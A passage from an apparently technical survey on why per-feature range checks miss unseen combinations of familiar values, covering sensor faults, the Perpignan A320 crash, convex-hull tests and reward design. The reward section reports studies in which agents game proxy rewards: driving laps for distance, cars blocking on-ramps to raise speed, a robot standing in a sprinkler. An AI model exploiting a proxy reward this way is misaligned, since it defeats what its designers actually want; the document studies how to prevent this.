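A few unsuitable columns can cause false alarms. Pullu and colleagues ran a feature-by-feature test on data from the online retailer Trendyol after injecting artificial changes into some of it. The test raised an alarm for every part of the data, including the unchanged parts, because some columns resembled ID numbers and differed between the two samples being compared. A range check would similarly flag every new order if one column were an order number that only rises.

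Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) report in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* that checking each sensor against fixed limits is the most widely used method for detecting satellite anomalies and works well in surprisingly many situations. But they also report many anomalies that only show up when several channels are considered together.

On six channels from one mission, limits of five standard deviations, calculated separately for each channel, caught 17% of the annotated events. Limits of three standard deviations caught 43%, but almost all the alarms were false. A neural network that forecasts each channel caught 89%, but most of its alarms were also false. Some of the events that the limits missed may have been odd sequences within one channel rather than odd combinations of values across channels. On the full set of channels from another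 mission, where many events involved sudden large changes, the five-deviation limits did better than any other method tested.

### Stuck and swapped sensors

New combinations can come from faults, interventions, new sites, or an agent that seeks out extreme combinations. A common fault is a stuck sensor, which keeps giving the same reading while the quantity it measures changes. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, notes that the stuck value can lie within the expected operating range. A range check will never flag such a value.

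Stuck sensors contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, whose vanes turn to align with the oncoming air. Water got into at least two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official investigation. At about 32,000 feet the water froze, and vanes 1 and 2 stuck at about 4 degrees. These positions were consistent with cruising flight, and the crew didn't notice, according to the investigators' report as quoted by the aviation site Code7700. The vanes stayed there until the flight ended about 40 minutes later, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

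The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the system that prevents a stall. The frozen vanes kept that system from activating. By the time the third sensor set off a stall warning, the speed had fallen to 99 knots and the nose was 18.6 degrees up. The crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

A range check on vanes 1 and 2 would have accepted their readings throughout, because 4 degrees is an ordinary angle in cruise. Comparing the two vanes with each other wouldn't have helped, since they had frozen at nearly the same angle. Only a comparison with a working measurement, such as the third vane's angle or the aircraft's speed and pitch, could have revealed the fault.

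Swapping two sensors can leave every feature's range unchanged. If a technician swapped the cables of thermometers B and C from the table of five readings, the log would show 64 °C for B when A, on the same pipe, reads 20 °C, but the check would still accept all five rows.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by replaying a sensor's old data. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, imitated this by shuffling the readings of one of 25 simulated sensors. They then tried to identify that sensor by comparing a batch of readings with clean data. A test that looked at each sensor separately had a recall of 0.00, so it found essentially none of the attacks. Their best method checked whether each sensor still had its usual relation to the others. It identified the right sensor in 96% of attacks when that relation was about as strong as a correlation of 0.5 between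 two normally distributed features, but in only 13% when it was closer to a correlation of 0.1.

Natural changes over time made attacks much harder to detect in real data. The tests used measurements of household energy use and readings from gas sensors. With the rows in random order, a version of the method designed for time series detected 96% of attacks on the energy data and 100% on the gas data. With the rows in their real order, it detected 9% and 2%. The version not designed for time series raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack.

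### Changing one variable

An intervention can change one feature without changing others that usually change with it. Political scientists imagine such an intervention when they ask what would happen if an autocracy became a democracy.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, studied this question with a data set in which each row describes one country in one year. The features were regime type, trade openness, infant mortality, population density, the share of the population in the military, and the effectiveness of the legislature. They changed every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, leaving the other features alone. Then they checked which of the 5,814 altered cases lay in the convex hull of the real data.

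Only 28.4% did. They also tried smaller changes involving partial democracies, which more often stayed inside the hull.

| Change of regime | Country-years | In the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% |

A hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside the hull, as was a hypothetical fully democratic Saudi Arabia in the same year. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways.

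King and Zeng did not test range checks, but a range check would accept all 5,814 altered cases, including the 71.6% outside the hull. Every value in an altered case already appears somewhere in the data, since both types of regime occur there and the other features haven't changed.

Even the altered cases inside the hull had few close neighbours. King and Zeng counted a real country-year as nearby if its differences from the altered case, each measured as a share of that feature's range, averaged no more than 10%. For autocracies turned into full democracies, an average of 2.4% of the data was nearby. For only those inside the hull, the average was 8.2%.

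The 71.6% needs a baseline, because ordinary new inputs can also fall outside the hull. The unaltered country-years can't provide one, since the hull contains them by construction. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, measured how often held-out test rows fall outside the hull of the training data. About 52% did in a census data set on income, 54% in a financial risk data set and 15% in a medical data set with more than a million records. They stress that an input outside the hull isn't necessarily out-of-distribution.

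Some of King and Zeng's 71.6% could therefore reflect gaps that any new country-year might fall into. These gaps probably don't explain most of it, because their data have only a few features, while the financial and medical data sets have 23 each. The large difference between the two directions of change also suggests that the regime itself matters. Autocracies rarely resemble full democracies in their other features.

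Yousefzadeh and Cao give a medical example of a new combination within the training ranges. Suppose the patients in a training set are between 25 and 60 years old, but the Hispanic patients among them are all between 30 and 40. A model would have to extrapolate for a 50-year-old Hispanic patient, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is new.

### A new site

Two features can move together at the training site but not elsewhere. Suppose a pump supplies a cooling system, so it works hardest on hot days. At another plant, the same kind of pump supplies a heating system and works hardest on cold days. The load and the outdoor temperature might cover the same ranges at both plants, but a heavy load on a cold day is new to a model trained on data from the first.

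Ecologists have this problem when they use a species' known locations to learn which climates suit it, then predict where else it could live. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warns that people tend to overlook new combinations of predictor values when each value is within its sampled range.

Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, measured how common such combinations are for *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. They used a method based on Mahalanobis distance to compare the climate data used to fit the model with conditions around the world. A range check would have accepted 10,785 places, because every climate variable there was within range, but 6,617 of them (61%) had unfamiliar combinations of climate, with distorted correlations between the variables. The model's predictions for those places could still be correct, but the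 data used to fit it provide little direct evidence either way.

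## What is a designed reward worth at a combination never seen in training?

A designed reward is a formula a person writes, using chosen features, to tell a learning agent what to pursue. The person usually tests it on the situations that come up in training. If two features rise and fall together in those situations, the tests can't show which one should be rewarded.

Suppose a delivery robot drives 60 km and delivers 120 parcels on an average day, with standard deviations of 10 km and 20 parcels. The two features have a correlation of 0.95. The owner wants parcels delivered but writes a reward for distance driven, because the odometer is easy to read.

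The mistake barely shows in training because driving and parcels, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, differ by only about $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)} = 0.32$ on a typical day. Even at the extremes they stay close. Out of 100 days, the one with the most driving is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in parcels, and the one with the most parcels is 2.5 above.

Then the robot learns to drive laps of the ring road. A day with 80 km and 80 parcels is 2 standard deviations above the mean for distance and 2 below it for parcels. In training, an 80 km day would have had about 158 parcels. Both values are within their training ranges, so the day passes a range check, but they differ by 4 standard deviations, nearly 13 times the usual gap. The day ranks among the best under a reward for distance and among the worst under a reward for parcels.

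### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced the idea that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about its designer's intent, rather than as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer really wants in the training environment. The written reward is therefore weak evidence about what the designer wants in situations that training didn't include.

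They consider rewards of the form $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals when an agent follows the written reward in training. The probability that the designer's true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the written reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. $Z(w)$ adds up the numerator over all the rewards the designer could have written, so weights don't gain probability just by giving every behaviour a high score.

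The delivery robot's training days would have been nearly the same whether it was rewarded for distance or for parcels. The written reward is therefore almost as likely to come from an owner who cares about parcels as from one who cares about distance, so the robot should treat both as possible.

The researchers' agent handles this uncertainty by sampling many possible weights and picking the plan with the best worst-case reward. The day of laps scores 2 if the owner wants distance and −2 if the owner wants parcels. A busy day at (+1, +1) scores 1 either way, so the agent picks the busy day. An agent that averaged over the two possibilities would make the same choice here, but it would be following a single reward with average weights and ignoring how much the possible rewards differ.

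"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target. In one experiment, two sensors always agreed in training about whether a cell was grass, dirt or target. The test maps added lava, which looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Both readings had appeared in training, but never in that combination. The agent using inverse reward design entered lava cells less often than one that took the written reward literally.

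In a harder test, the robot had 50 raw features and no direct signal for lava. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalise lava fit the training environment just as well as the designer's reward. The robot did worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

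Worst-case planning also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. Their method also assumes that the reward is linear. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only a prior over possible rewards and a feasible way to update it.

### Sixty-four corners

With more features, almost every corner of the box breaks some relation that held in training. Suppose a reward has six features, every pair has a correlation of 0.95, and a person rates $n$ training situations so that we can infer the weights. The ratings are $y = Xw + e$, where each row of $X$ holds one situation's features in standard deviations and the errors $e$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares gives

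$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y = w + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top e,$$

so the covariance matrix of $\hat w$ is $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. For standardised features $X^\top X$ is about $nR$. The inferred reward at a new input $x$ is $x^\top \hat w$, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2\, x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, x^\top R^{-1} x.$$

The factor multiplying $\sigma^2$ on the left is the leverage of $x$. On the right, $x^\top R^{-1}x$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$, which averages 6 over the training situations.

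The corners at one standard deviation from the mean on every axis are easy to work out. If $m$ features are at −1 and the rest at +1, the formula for $D^2$ used for the thermometers in the tank gives

$$D^2 = 20\left(6 - \frac{0.95\,(6-2m)^2}{5.75}\right).$$

The last column of the table assumes 100 ratings with $\sigma = 1$.

| Features reversed | Corners | $D^2$ | Standard error of the reward |
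|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| One | 12 | 67 | 0.82 |
| Two | 30 | 107 | 1.03 |
| Three | 20 | 120 | 1.10 |

All 64 corners are well within the training ranges, yet at 62 of them the variance of the reward is at least 64 times that at the two aligned corners. More ratings of ordinary situations would reduce this variance slowly. At a corner with three features reversed, it would take about 11,500 such ratings to bring the standard error down to 0.10. If the features were perfectly correlated, no number of these ratings would be enough.

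Rating the unusual situation itself is far more efficient. At a corner with three features reversed, the inverse of the variance is $n/(120\sigma^2)$. An ordinary rating adds about $1/(120\sigma^2)$ to it and a rating at the corner adds $1/\sigma^2$, so one rating at the corner reduces the variance there as much as about 120 ordinary ones.

### Where an optimiser goes

These errors matter because optimising a reward can lead agents straight to such corners. A linear reward is a sum of terms $w_j x_j$, and each term is greatest at the feature's upper limit if $w_j$ is positive and at its lower limit if $w_j$ is negative. The reward is therefore highest at a corner of the box, and the signs of the weights determine which one.

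If the features rise together and all the weights are positive, that corner is aligned and may be close to real data. But many rewards give a benefit positive weight and its drawback negative weight. Suppose a reward adds speed and subtracts energy use with equal weight, and that the two have a correlation of 0.95 in training. Over a box reaching two standard deviations each way, the reward is highest at (+2, −2), where speed is high and energy use is low, and its value there is 4. Within the ellipse that holds 99% of training situations, the highest possible reward is 0.96, so over three quarters of the reward at the corner depends on a combination never seen in training.

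Noise in the ratings can also affect which corner of the box has the highest fitted reward. Suppose the delivery robot's owner rates 100 days purely by parcels, with errors of one standard deviation. The fitted weight on distance should be zero, but it has a standard error of 0.32 and is negative about half the time. When it is negative, the fitted reward is highest at the corner with the most parcels and the least driving.

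Nonlinear models have a similar problem. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) describes an optimiser that searched for engine settings using a neural network's predictions. Under box limits, the optimum tended to move to regions without training data, and an early version chose an engine whose predicted emissions were negative. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025) call this exploitation of a model's errors "objective hacking" in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of methods that optimise from a fixed data set.

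### Keeping the search near the data

The prediction profiler in the statistics program JMP lets users adjust a model's inputs and find the settings with the best predicted result. By default, it limits each continuous feature to its training range, so the search region is a box. In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) added a limit on leverage.

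One of their examples predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. They fitted a linear model to 289 patients and used the profiler to find the feature values with the highest predicted progression. That combination had a leverage of 8.62, while no patient in the training data had a leverage above 0.18. At 8.62, the standard error of the prediction is roughly twice the standard deviation of progression across patients.

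The combination was also physically impossible because it paired high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which includes LDL. With the limit on, the profiler found an optimum where the two levels were consistent.

For models other than linear regression, Ash and colleagues limit a version of squared Mahalanobis distance to its mean over the training data plus three standard deviations. They shrink the estimated covariances towards zero, which keeps the distance usable when there are more features than rows and makes the limit looser when data are scarce.

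They tried this on 6,253 production runs of steel drive shafts, using a neural network to find settings that would minimise surface pitting. The unrestricted optimum broke many of the usual relations between settings. Restricting the search to settings near the data barely lowered the combined measure of predicted quality. Both scores are the network's predictions, though, and the paper reports no production runs at either setting.

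Lancaster, who develops the software, said in a demonstration of JMP Pro 16 that the limit is off by default. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025) still lists leverage as the default measure for standard least squares models. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) uses the convex hull of the data as its search region and mentions a Mahalanobis ellipsoid as an alternative.

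Agents that learn by trial and error can stay near the data too. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies rewards that correlate with the true goal under a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was short commutes and the written reward was average speed. The two were correlated in ordinary driving. Self-driving cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

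The researchers then added a penalty for states and actions that were rare under the base policy. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Training used this reward only in the last column.

| Simulation | Base policy | Written reward alone | With penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
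| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the written reward alone did worse than the base policy every time, and adding the penalty reversed this. These figures use the best penalty strength of those tried, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward. The failures also involved unfamiliar values, not only new combinations of familiar ones, since a driver stuck on a ramp has a far longer commute than any in normal traffic.

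Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how badly such a policy could do. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. If the written and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ there, and a new policy gains $G$ in written reward, its gain in true reward is at least

$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2},$$

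where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions is from the old one. The guarantee requires that the new policy do nothing the base policy never did. Beyond that region, Liu and colleagues note, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be.

For normally distributed features whose means shift while their spread and correlations stay the same, $\chi^2 = e^{D^2}-1$, where $D^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the shift. If the delivery robot's average distance and parcel count both rise by one standard deviation, $D^2$ is 1.03, and any true reward whose correlation with distance was 0.95 must rise by at least 0.67 standard deviations. If distance rises by one standard deviation and parcels fall by one, $D^2$ is 40, and the formula allows a loss of 150 million standard deviations, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

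In five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues trained policies to do well under the worst reward consistent with the correlation. These policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A version that assumed a linear reward over known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward used features missing from training.

### Experiments with new combinations

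Robot experiments show the same ambiguity in learned rewards. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried to teach a simulated robot arm to avoid a laptop with an irrelevant cup beside it. When they taught by moving the arm away, all four models learned to avoid the area where both objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the reason.

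The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. One model now learned something close to the right preference. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth didn't connect the preference with the laptop. So separating the objects was necessary here, but it wasn't enough for every model.

A robot can also ask for the missing information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations, since the person may have ignored them. It names these features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. This recovered the person's reward better than random questions did. But the method checks the spread of each feature separately, so it could easily miss that two features move together. If a person controls one of them carefully, the other will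 also vary little and may look important.

Another option is to choose training situations more carefully. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent can learn the wrong goal when situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare in training. The paper's method trains agents to minimise their worst shortfall from the best possible result in any situation, so even rare situations matter. This made agents more robust, though they sometimes still pursued the wrong goal.

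An agent can fail at a new combination even if its reward is correct, because it also has to predict future reward. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to drive through a roundabout where the other traffic was either all cars or all bicycles, then tested them in traffic that mixed the two. One method they tested, conservative Q-learning, learns from a fixed log and is designed to avoid overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. It predicted similar future rewards for familiar and mixed traffic, even though some drives in mixed traffic failed.

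In a combat game, Duan and colleagues trained units in teams of a single type and tested them in mixed teams. Performance fell by 55.2% with five units per side and by 33.3% with three. Replacing one unit's controller with a diffusion model that received the unit types as an input avoided some of this loss, raising the success rate by 23.1% and 16.7%, respectively. In the roundabout, a similar model had almost half as many crashes as the other methods.

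### When an unseen corner does no harm

Some empty corners are unreachable. No patient has more LDL than total cholesterol, so a wrong prediction there can mislead someone who optimises over a spreadsheet but can't affect a real patient's readings. The delivery robot probably can't deliver 160 parcels in 40 km either. But the opposite corner is easy to reach, because the robot only has to drive around without delivering anything.

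Unreachable combinations can also appear in the measurements. In the tomato simulation, the robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The robot received the written reward for this even though the plants were dry.

A reward formula can also be right everywhere. If the owner had paid for parcels, the reward would have correctly ranked the day of laps among the worst, even though training contained no such day. High leverage at a point means that the training situations provide little evidence about the reward there. The formula may still be right, and the designer may have good reasons from outside the data to trust it.

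Caution about unfamiliar combinations can harm performance, but the harm depends on more than how cautious an agent is. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, proved for an idealised setting that even extreme pessimism about rewards needn't harm performance in new situations, as long as the agent treats equivalent situations alike. Milder pessimism can do worse if it makes the agent treat them differently. For example, if most of the delivery robot's data come from the north of a town, a penalty for unfamiliar inputs could make it avoid identical streets in the south.

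King and Zeng give a limit on how much two models can disagree away from the data. Suppose models $g_1$ and $g_2$ give the same prediction at a point $x^*$ where there are plenty of data, and their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$. Between $x^*$ and a new input $x$, the first model's prediction can change by at most $L_1\|x-x^*\|$ and the second's by at most $L_2\|x-x^*\|$. By the triangle inequality,

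$$|g_1(x)-g_2(x)| \le (L_1+L_2)\,\|x-x^*\|.$$

The slopes of two rewards and the distance from a point where they agree give only an upper limit on how much the rewards can differ. For the delivery robot, the distance reward and the parcel reward each have a slope of 1 and agree at the average day. Both (+2, −2) and (+2, +2) are 2.83 from the average day, so the rewards can differ by at most 5.7 at either combination. They differ by 4 at (+2, −2) and agree exactly at (+2, +2), so distance from the average day alone can't show whether the choice between them matters.

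The slopes are assumptions too, and they have to hold all the way from $x^*$ to $x$, including where there are no data. King and Zeng point out that a model's form can be checked only near the data. The limit also fails for rewards that jump, such as one that deducts a fixed amount as soon as a parcel is late.

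## Do more boxes, rotated boxes or a convex hull remove the empty space?

Rotated boxes, convex hulls and sets of small boxes each remove some of the empty space. A rotated box follows straight-line correlation, and a convex hull also cuts off the corners. A set of small boxes can follow a curve or leave out the gap between two clusters. But hulls and small boxes reject many more ordinary inputs unless the training set is very large.

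### Turning the box

Principal component analysis gives perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated. A range check can use these axes instead of the original features, comparing an input's position along each axis with the smallest and largest positions in training. The accepted region is still a box, but it is rotated to line up with the data.

For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, one axis follows the sum of the readings and the other their difference. A box that reaches three standard deviations either way along each axis is 41 °C long and 9.5 °C wide. It has 44% of the area of the original square and excludes the pair (70, 50).

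With $d$ features, the variances along the axes are the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the correlation matrix. A box that reaches $k$ standard deviations each way then has volume

$$\prod_{j=1}^d 2k\sqrt{\lambda_j} = (2k)^d \sqrt{\det R}.$$

Rotating the box therefore multiplies its volume by $\sqrt{\det R}$, the same factor by which correlation reduces the filled share. For the twenty thermometers in the tank, the rotated box is about 700 million times smaller. With 10,000 training rows, the estimated filled share rises from $5 \times 10^{-15}$ to $4 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as for twenty independent normal features.

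The rotated box still has empty corners, which account for the rest of the loss. Each range reaches about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the check accepts an input that is 3.8 standard deviations out along all twenty axes at once. That input has a squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ of 289, while 99% of ordinary readings have a $D^2$ below 37.6.

Rotation also can't remove empty space that comes from structure correlation misses. The cosine and sine signals from a shaft form a ring, and every rotated box around it is a square of the same size with the same empty middle. If a pipe is usually either idle or running, the rotated box still includes the gap between the two clusters.

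Turning the box can even add empty space. Suppose two independent features are uniform with equal spread. The variance is the same in every direction, so the box's orientation depends on chance variation in the sample. If the box is turned by 45°, it has twice the area of the square that holds the data, so half of it is empty.

A rotated box is also harder to interpret. A warning that the seventh component is out of range doesn't identify a faulty sensor, because each component can be a mix of all the sensor readings.

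### Checking pairs of features

Another option is to keep the original ranges and add a range for the sum and the difference of every pair of features, after putting the features on a common scale. With 10,000 training rows, the difference between the two thermometers would range about 8.6 °C in either direction. The check would reject (70, 50) and show the operator which two sensors disagree.

These extra ranges can remove a great deal of empty space. Take $d$ sensors on a pump that all follow the load, with readings scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that no two readings ever differ by more than $\delta$ in training. The share of the box that satisfies every limit on the differences is the probability that $d$ independent uniform numbers all lie within $\delta$ of one another:

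$$d\,\delta^{d-1} - (d-1)\,\delta^d.$$

For ten sensors and $\delta = 0.1$, that is $9.1 \times 10^{-9}$.

Checking $d$ single features, $d(d-1)/2$ pairwise sums and the same number of pairwise differences takes $d^2$ ranges. For 50 features, that means storing 5,000 numbers instead of 100. The bound on the false alarm rate also rises, from $2d/(n+1)$ to $2d^2/(n+1)$. With 50 features and 10,000 training rows, it goes from 1% to 50%, although the actual rate could be much lower because many of the ranges test partly the same thing.

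Like the quadrant check on the cart's parameters, these ranges can miss gaps that involve three or more features. Suppose a water main splits into two branches, each carrying 0 to 10 litres per second, with a meter on the main and on each branch. If the main reads 10 while the branches read 2 and 3, half the water is leaking. But every pair of readings is ordinary on its own; for example, a main at 10 and a branch at 2 would be normal if the other branch read 8. A rotated box would catch this leak, because the main's flow minus the two branch flows hardly varies in training.

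Sometimes neither check works. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions. Write 0 or 1 for the position of each switch, and 1 for the lamp if it is on. Only four combinations occur:

$$(0,0,0),\quad (0,1,1),\quad (1,0,1),\quad (1,1,0).$$

The number of ones is always even (even parity), yet every pair of features takes all four possible combinations of values. If the bulb fails, the input might be (1, 0, 0), which breaks the parity rule but passes every pairwise check. If the four allowed inputs are equally common, all the correlations are zero, so rotating the box doesn't help either.

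Checking triples would catch the broken bulb, but the same problem can occur with any number of features. If $d$ binary features always contain an even number of ones, any $d-1$ of them can take every combination of values, but half of the $2^d$ combinations of all $d$ features never occur.

### Ranges in many directions

The directions can also come from a neural network. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the features before applying its activation function, so a range check on that sum limits the data in one more direction. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) applies this idea to networks already trained to classify ordinary data. For each neuron in the first two hidden layers, it records the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the neuron's values in training. An input's anomaly score is the number of neurons whose values fall outside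 their ranges.

Hinkamp and colleagues tested this on 12 data tables with at least 30 features each, using networks with 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons per hidden layer. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary input (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). The method averaged at least 0.79 with every network size, compared with 0.76 for the best of 18 other detectors. They used only tables on which their networks classified at least 70% of ordinary test rows correctly, so the method might do worse where the network has learned less about the data.

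### The convex hull

Range checks in every possible direction would together accept exactly the convex hull of the training data. Any input outside the hull is more extreme than every training row on some weighted sum of the features. The hull can therefore catch relations between any number of features. For the lamp, the hull is a tetrahedron that fills a third of the cube and leaves out the four combinations that never occur.

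Building the hull is impractical with many features. As King and Zeng explain, the number of faces can grow as $n^{d/2}$, and people had rarely attempted it with more than eight or nine features. Their test avoids building the hull at all. It looks for weights $\lambda_i$ that produce the new input $x$ from the training rows:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i x_i = x, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

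This is a linear programming problem with $n$ unknown weights and $d+1$ equations. Linear programming software normally first finds any solution that satisfies the constraints, then searches for the best one. The hull test needs only the first step, so King and Zeng set the objective function to zero. The calculation takes seconds even with very many features.

The five readings of thermometers A and B show how it works. The input (42, 42) is in the hull because it is a weighted average of three readings:

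$$\tfrac{1}{60}(20, 21) + \tfrac{30}{60}(35, 34) + \tfrac{29}{60}(50, 51) = (42, 42).$$

No weights can produce (25, 75). The two thermometers differ by at most 1 °C in each of the five readings, so they differ by at most 1 °C in any weighted average.

### Ordinary inputs outside the hull

With many features, there are so many directions that an ordinary new input is likely to be extreme in at least one. The theorem Balestriero and colleagues cite requires a training set that grows exponentially with the number of features.

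The training set may have to be larger still for the hull to contain nearly every new point. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, worked out how many points are enough for several kinds of distribution. For uniform points in a ball, this number grows as $e^{c d^2 \ln d}$ for some constant $c$. For normal data, it grows faster than any exponential in $d$ but slower than $e^{d^2}$. Heavy-tailed distributions need the fewest points, and an exponential number is enough, probably because a few extreme points stretch the hull around almost all the others.

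Even data with a low intrinsic dimension can need an exponentially large training set before its convex hull is likely to contain a new point. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a curve that winds around a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in higher dimensions. The curve turns in so many directions that its hull has as many dimensions as there are features. The training set had to grow exponentially with the number of features for its hull to keep the same chance of containing a new point, just as it did for normally distributed data. But when they placed normally distributed data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding features didn't change the required training set size. That size therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data, which can be much higher than the intrinsic dimension.

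They also tested images, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random and counted how many test images were in the hull of the training images.

| Test images in the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

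A hull check on 30 of these features would reject 99% of ordinary ImageNet images, even with about a million training images. An untrained version of the network gave similar figures for ImageNet (91%, 30% and 3%), so the fall does not depend on what the network had learned. The fall may not occur in every network, since Bonnasse-Gahot found a contrary result for the last hidden layer.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that if almost every new image is outside the hull and networks still classify images very well, being outside the hull can't be a reliable sign of poor performance.

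Evidence from smaller data sets suggests that predictions outside the hull are somewhat worse, but often still useful. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) compared F1 scores for test rows inside and outside the hull across 109 data sets. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
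|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Rows near the edge of the data could be harder to classify for reasons other than the hull, which may contribute to the gap. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that the hull is useless when there are more features than training rows, because the rows then lie in a flat subspace with no volume, and a new input almost never falls in it.

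### Empty space inside the hull

The hull can also accept too much, because it covers any gap in the middle of the data. The shaft signals form a ring, and the hull of that ring is a full disc, so a point where both signals are zero would pass the hull test.

If such gaps seem likely, King and Zeng suggest treating an input inside the hull as unsupported unless enough training rows are nearby, using the same 10% limit they applied to the altered country-years.

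### Many small boxes

A set of small boxes can follow a curve and leave gaps empty. Suppose the data lie along the main diagonal of a box with sides of length 1. We can cover the diagonal with $K$ boxes placed corner to corner, each with sides of length $1/K$. Their total volume is

$$K \times \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^d = K^{1-d}.$$

Ten small boxes placed along the data's diagonal together cover 10% of the original box's area with two features, and a billionth of its volume with ten. Within each small box, the data still run from corner to corner with empty space on either side. Real data have noise, so splitting the boxes further helps little once they are about as wide as the noise.

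Multiple boxes can follow a curve without special treatment. If we divide the shaft signals' ring into eight equal arcs and draw a box around each, the boxes cover 58% of the original square. That is still more than twice the area of the ring, but the boxes no longer cover the middle, so the check rejects a reading of zero on both signals.

Covering a $k$-dimensional surface inside a $d$-dimensional unit box takes about $m^k$ smaller boxes with sides of length $1/m$, and their total volume is about $m^{k-d}$. The number of boxes therefore depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension $k$, while the volume they remove also depends on the number of features $d$. If ten pump sensors depend only on the load and the room temperature, about 100 boxes with sides one tenth as long as the original box's cut the accepted volume to around $10^{-8}$ of the original.

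This quickly becomes impractical as $k$ rises. Pope and colleagues' lowest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension is 26. Covering a surface of that dimension with boxes half as wide as the original would take about $2^{26}$ boxes, or 67 million, which is dozens for every training image.

More boxes also leave fewer training rows in each, which makes the ranges too narrow. Suppose 10,000 rows form equal, well-separated groups, each with its own box, and the ten features are independent within each group. The formula for false alarms in a single box then gives the following rates.

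| Boxes | Rows per box | Ordinary inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2% |
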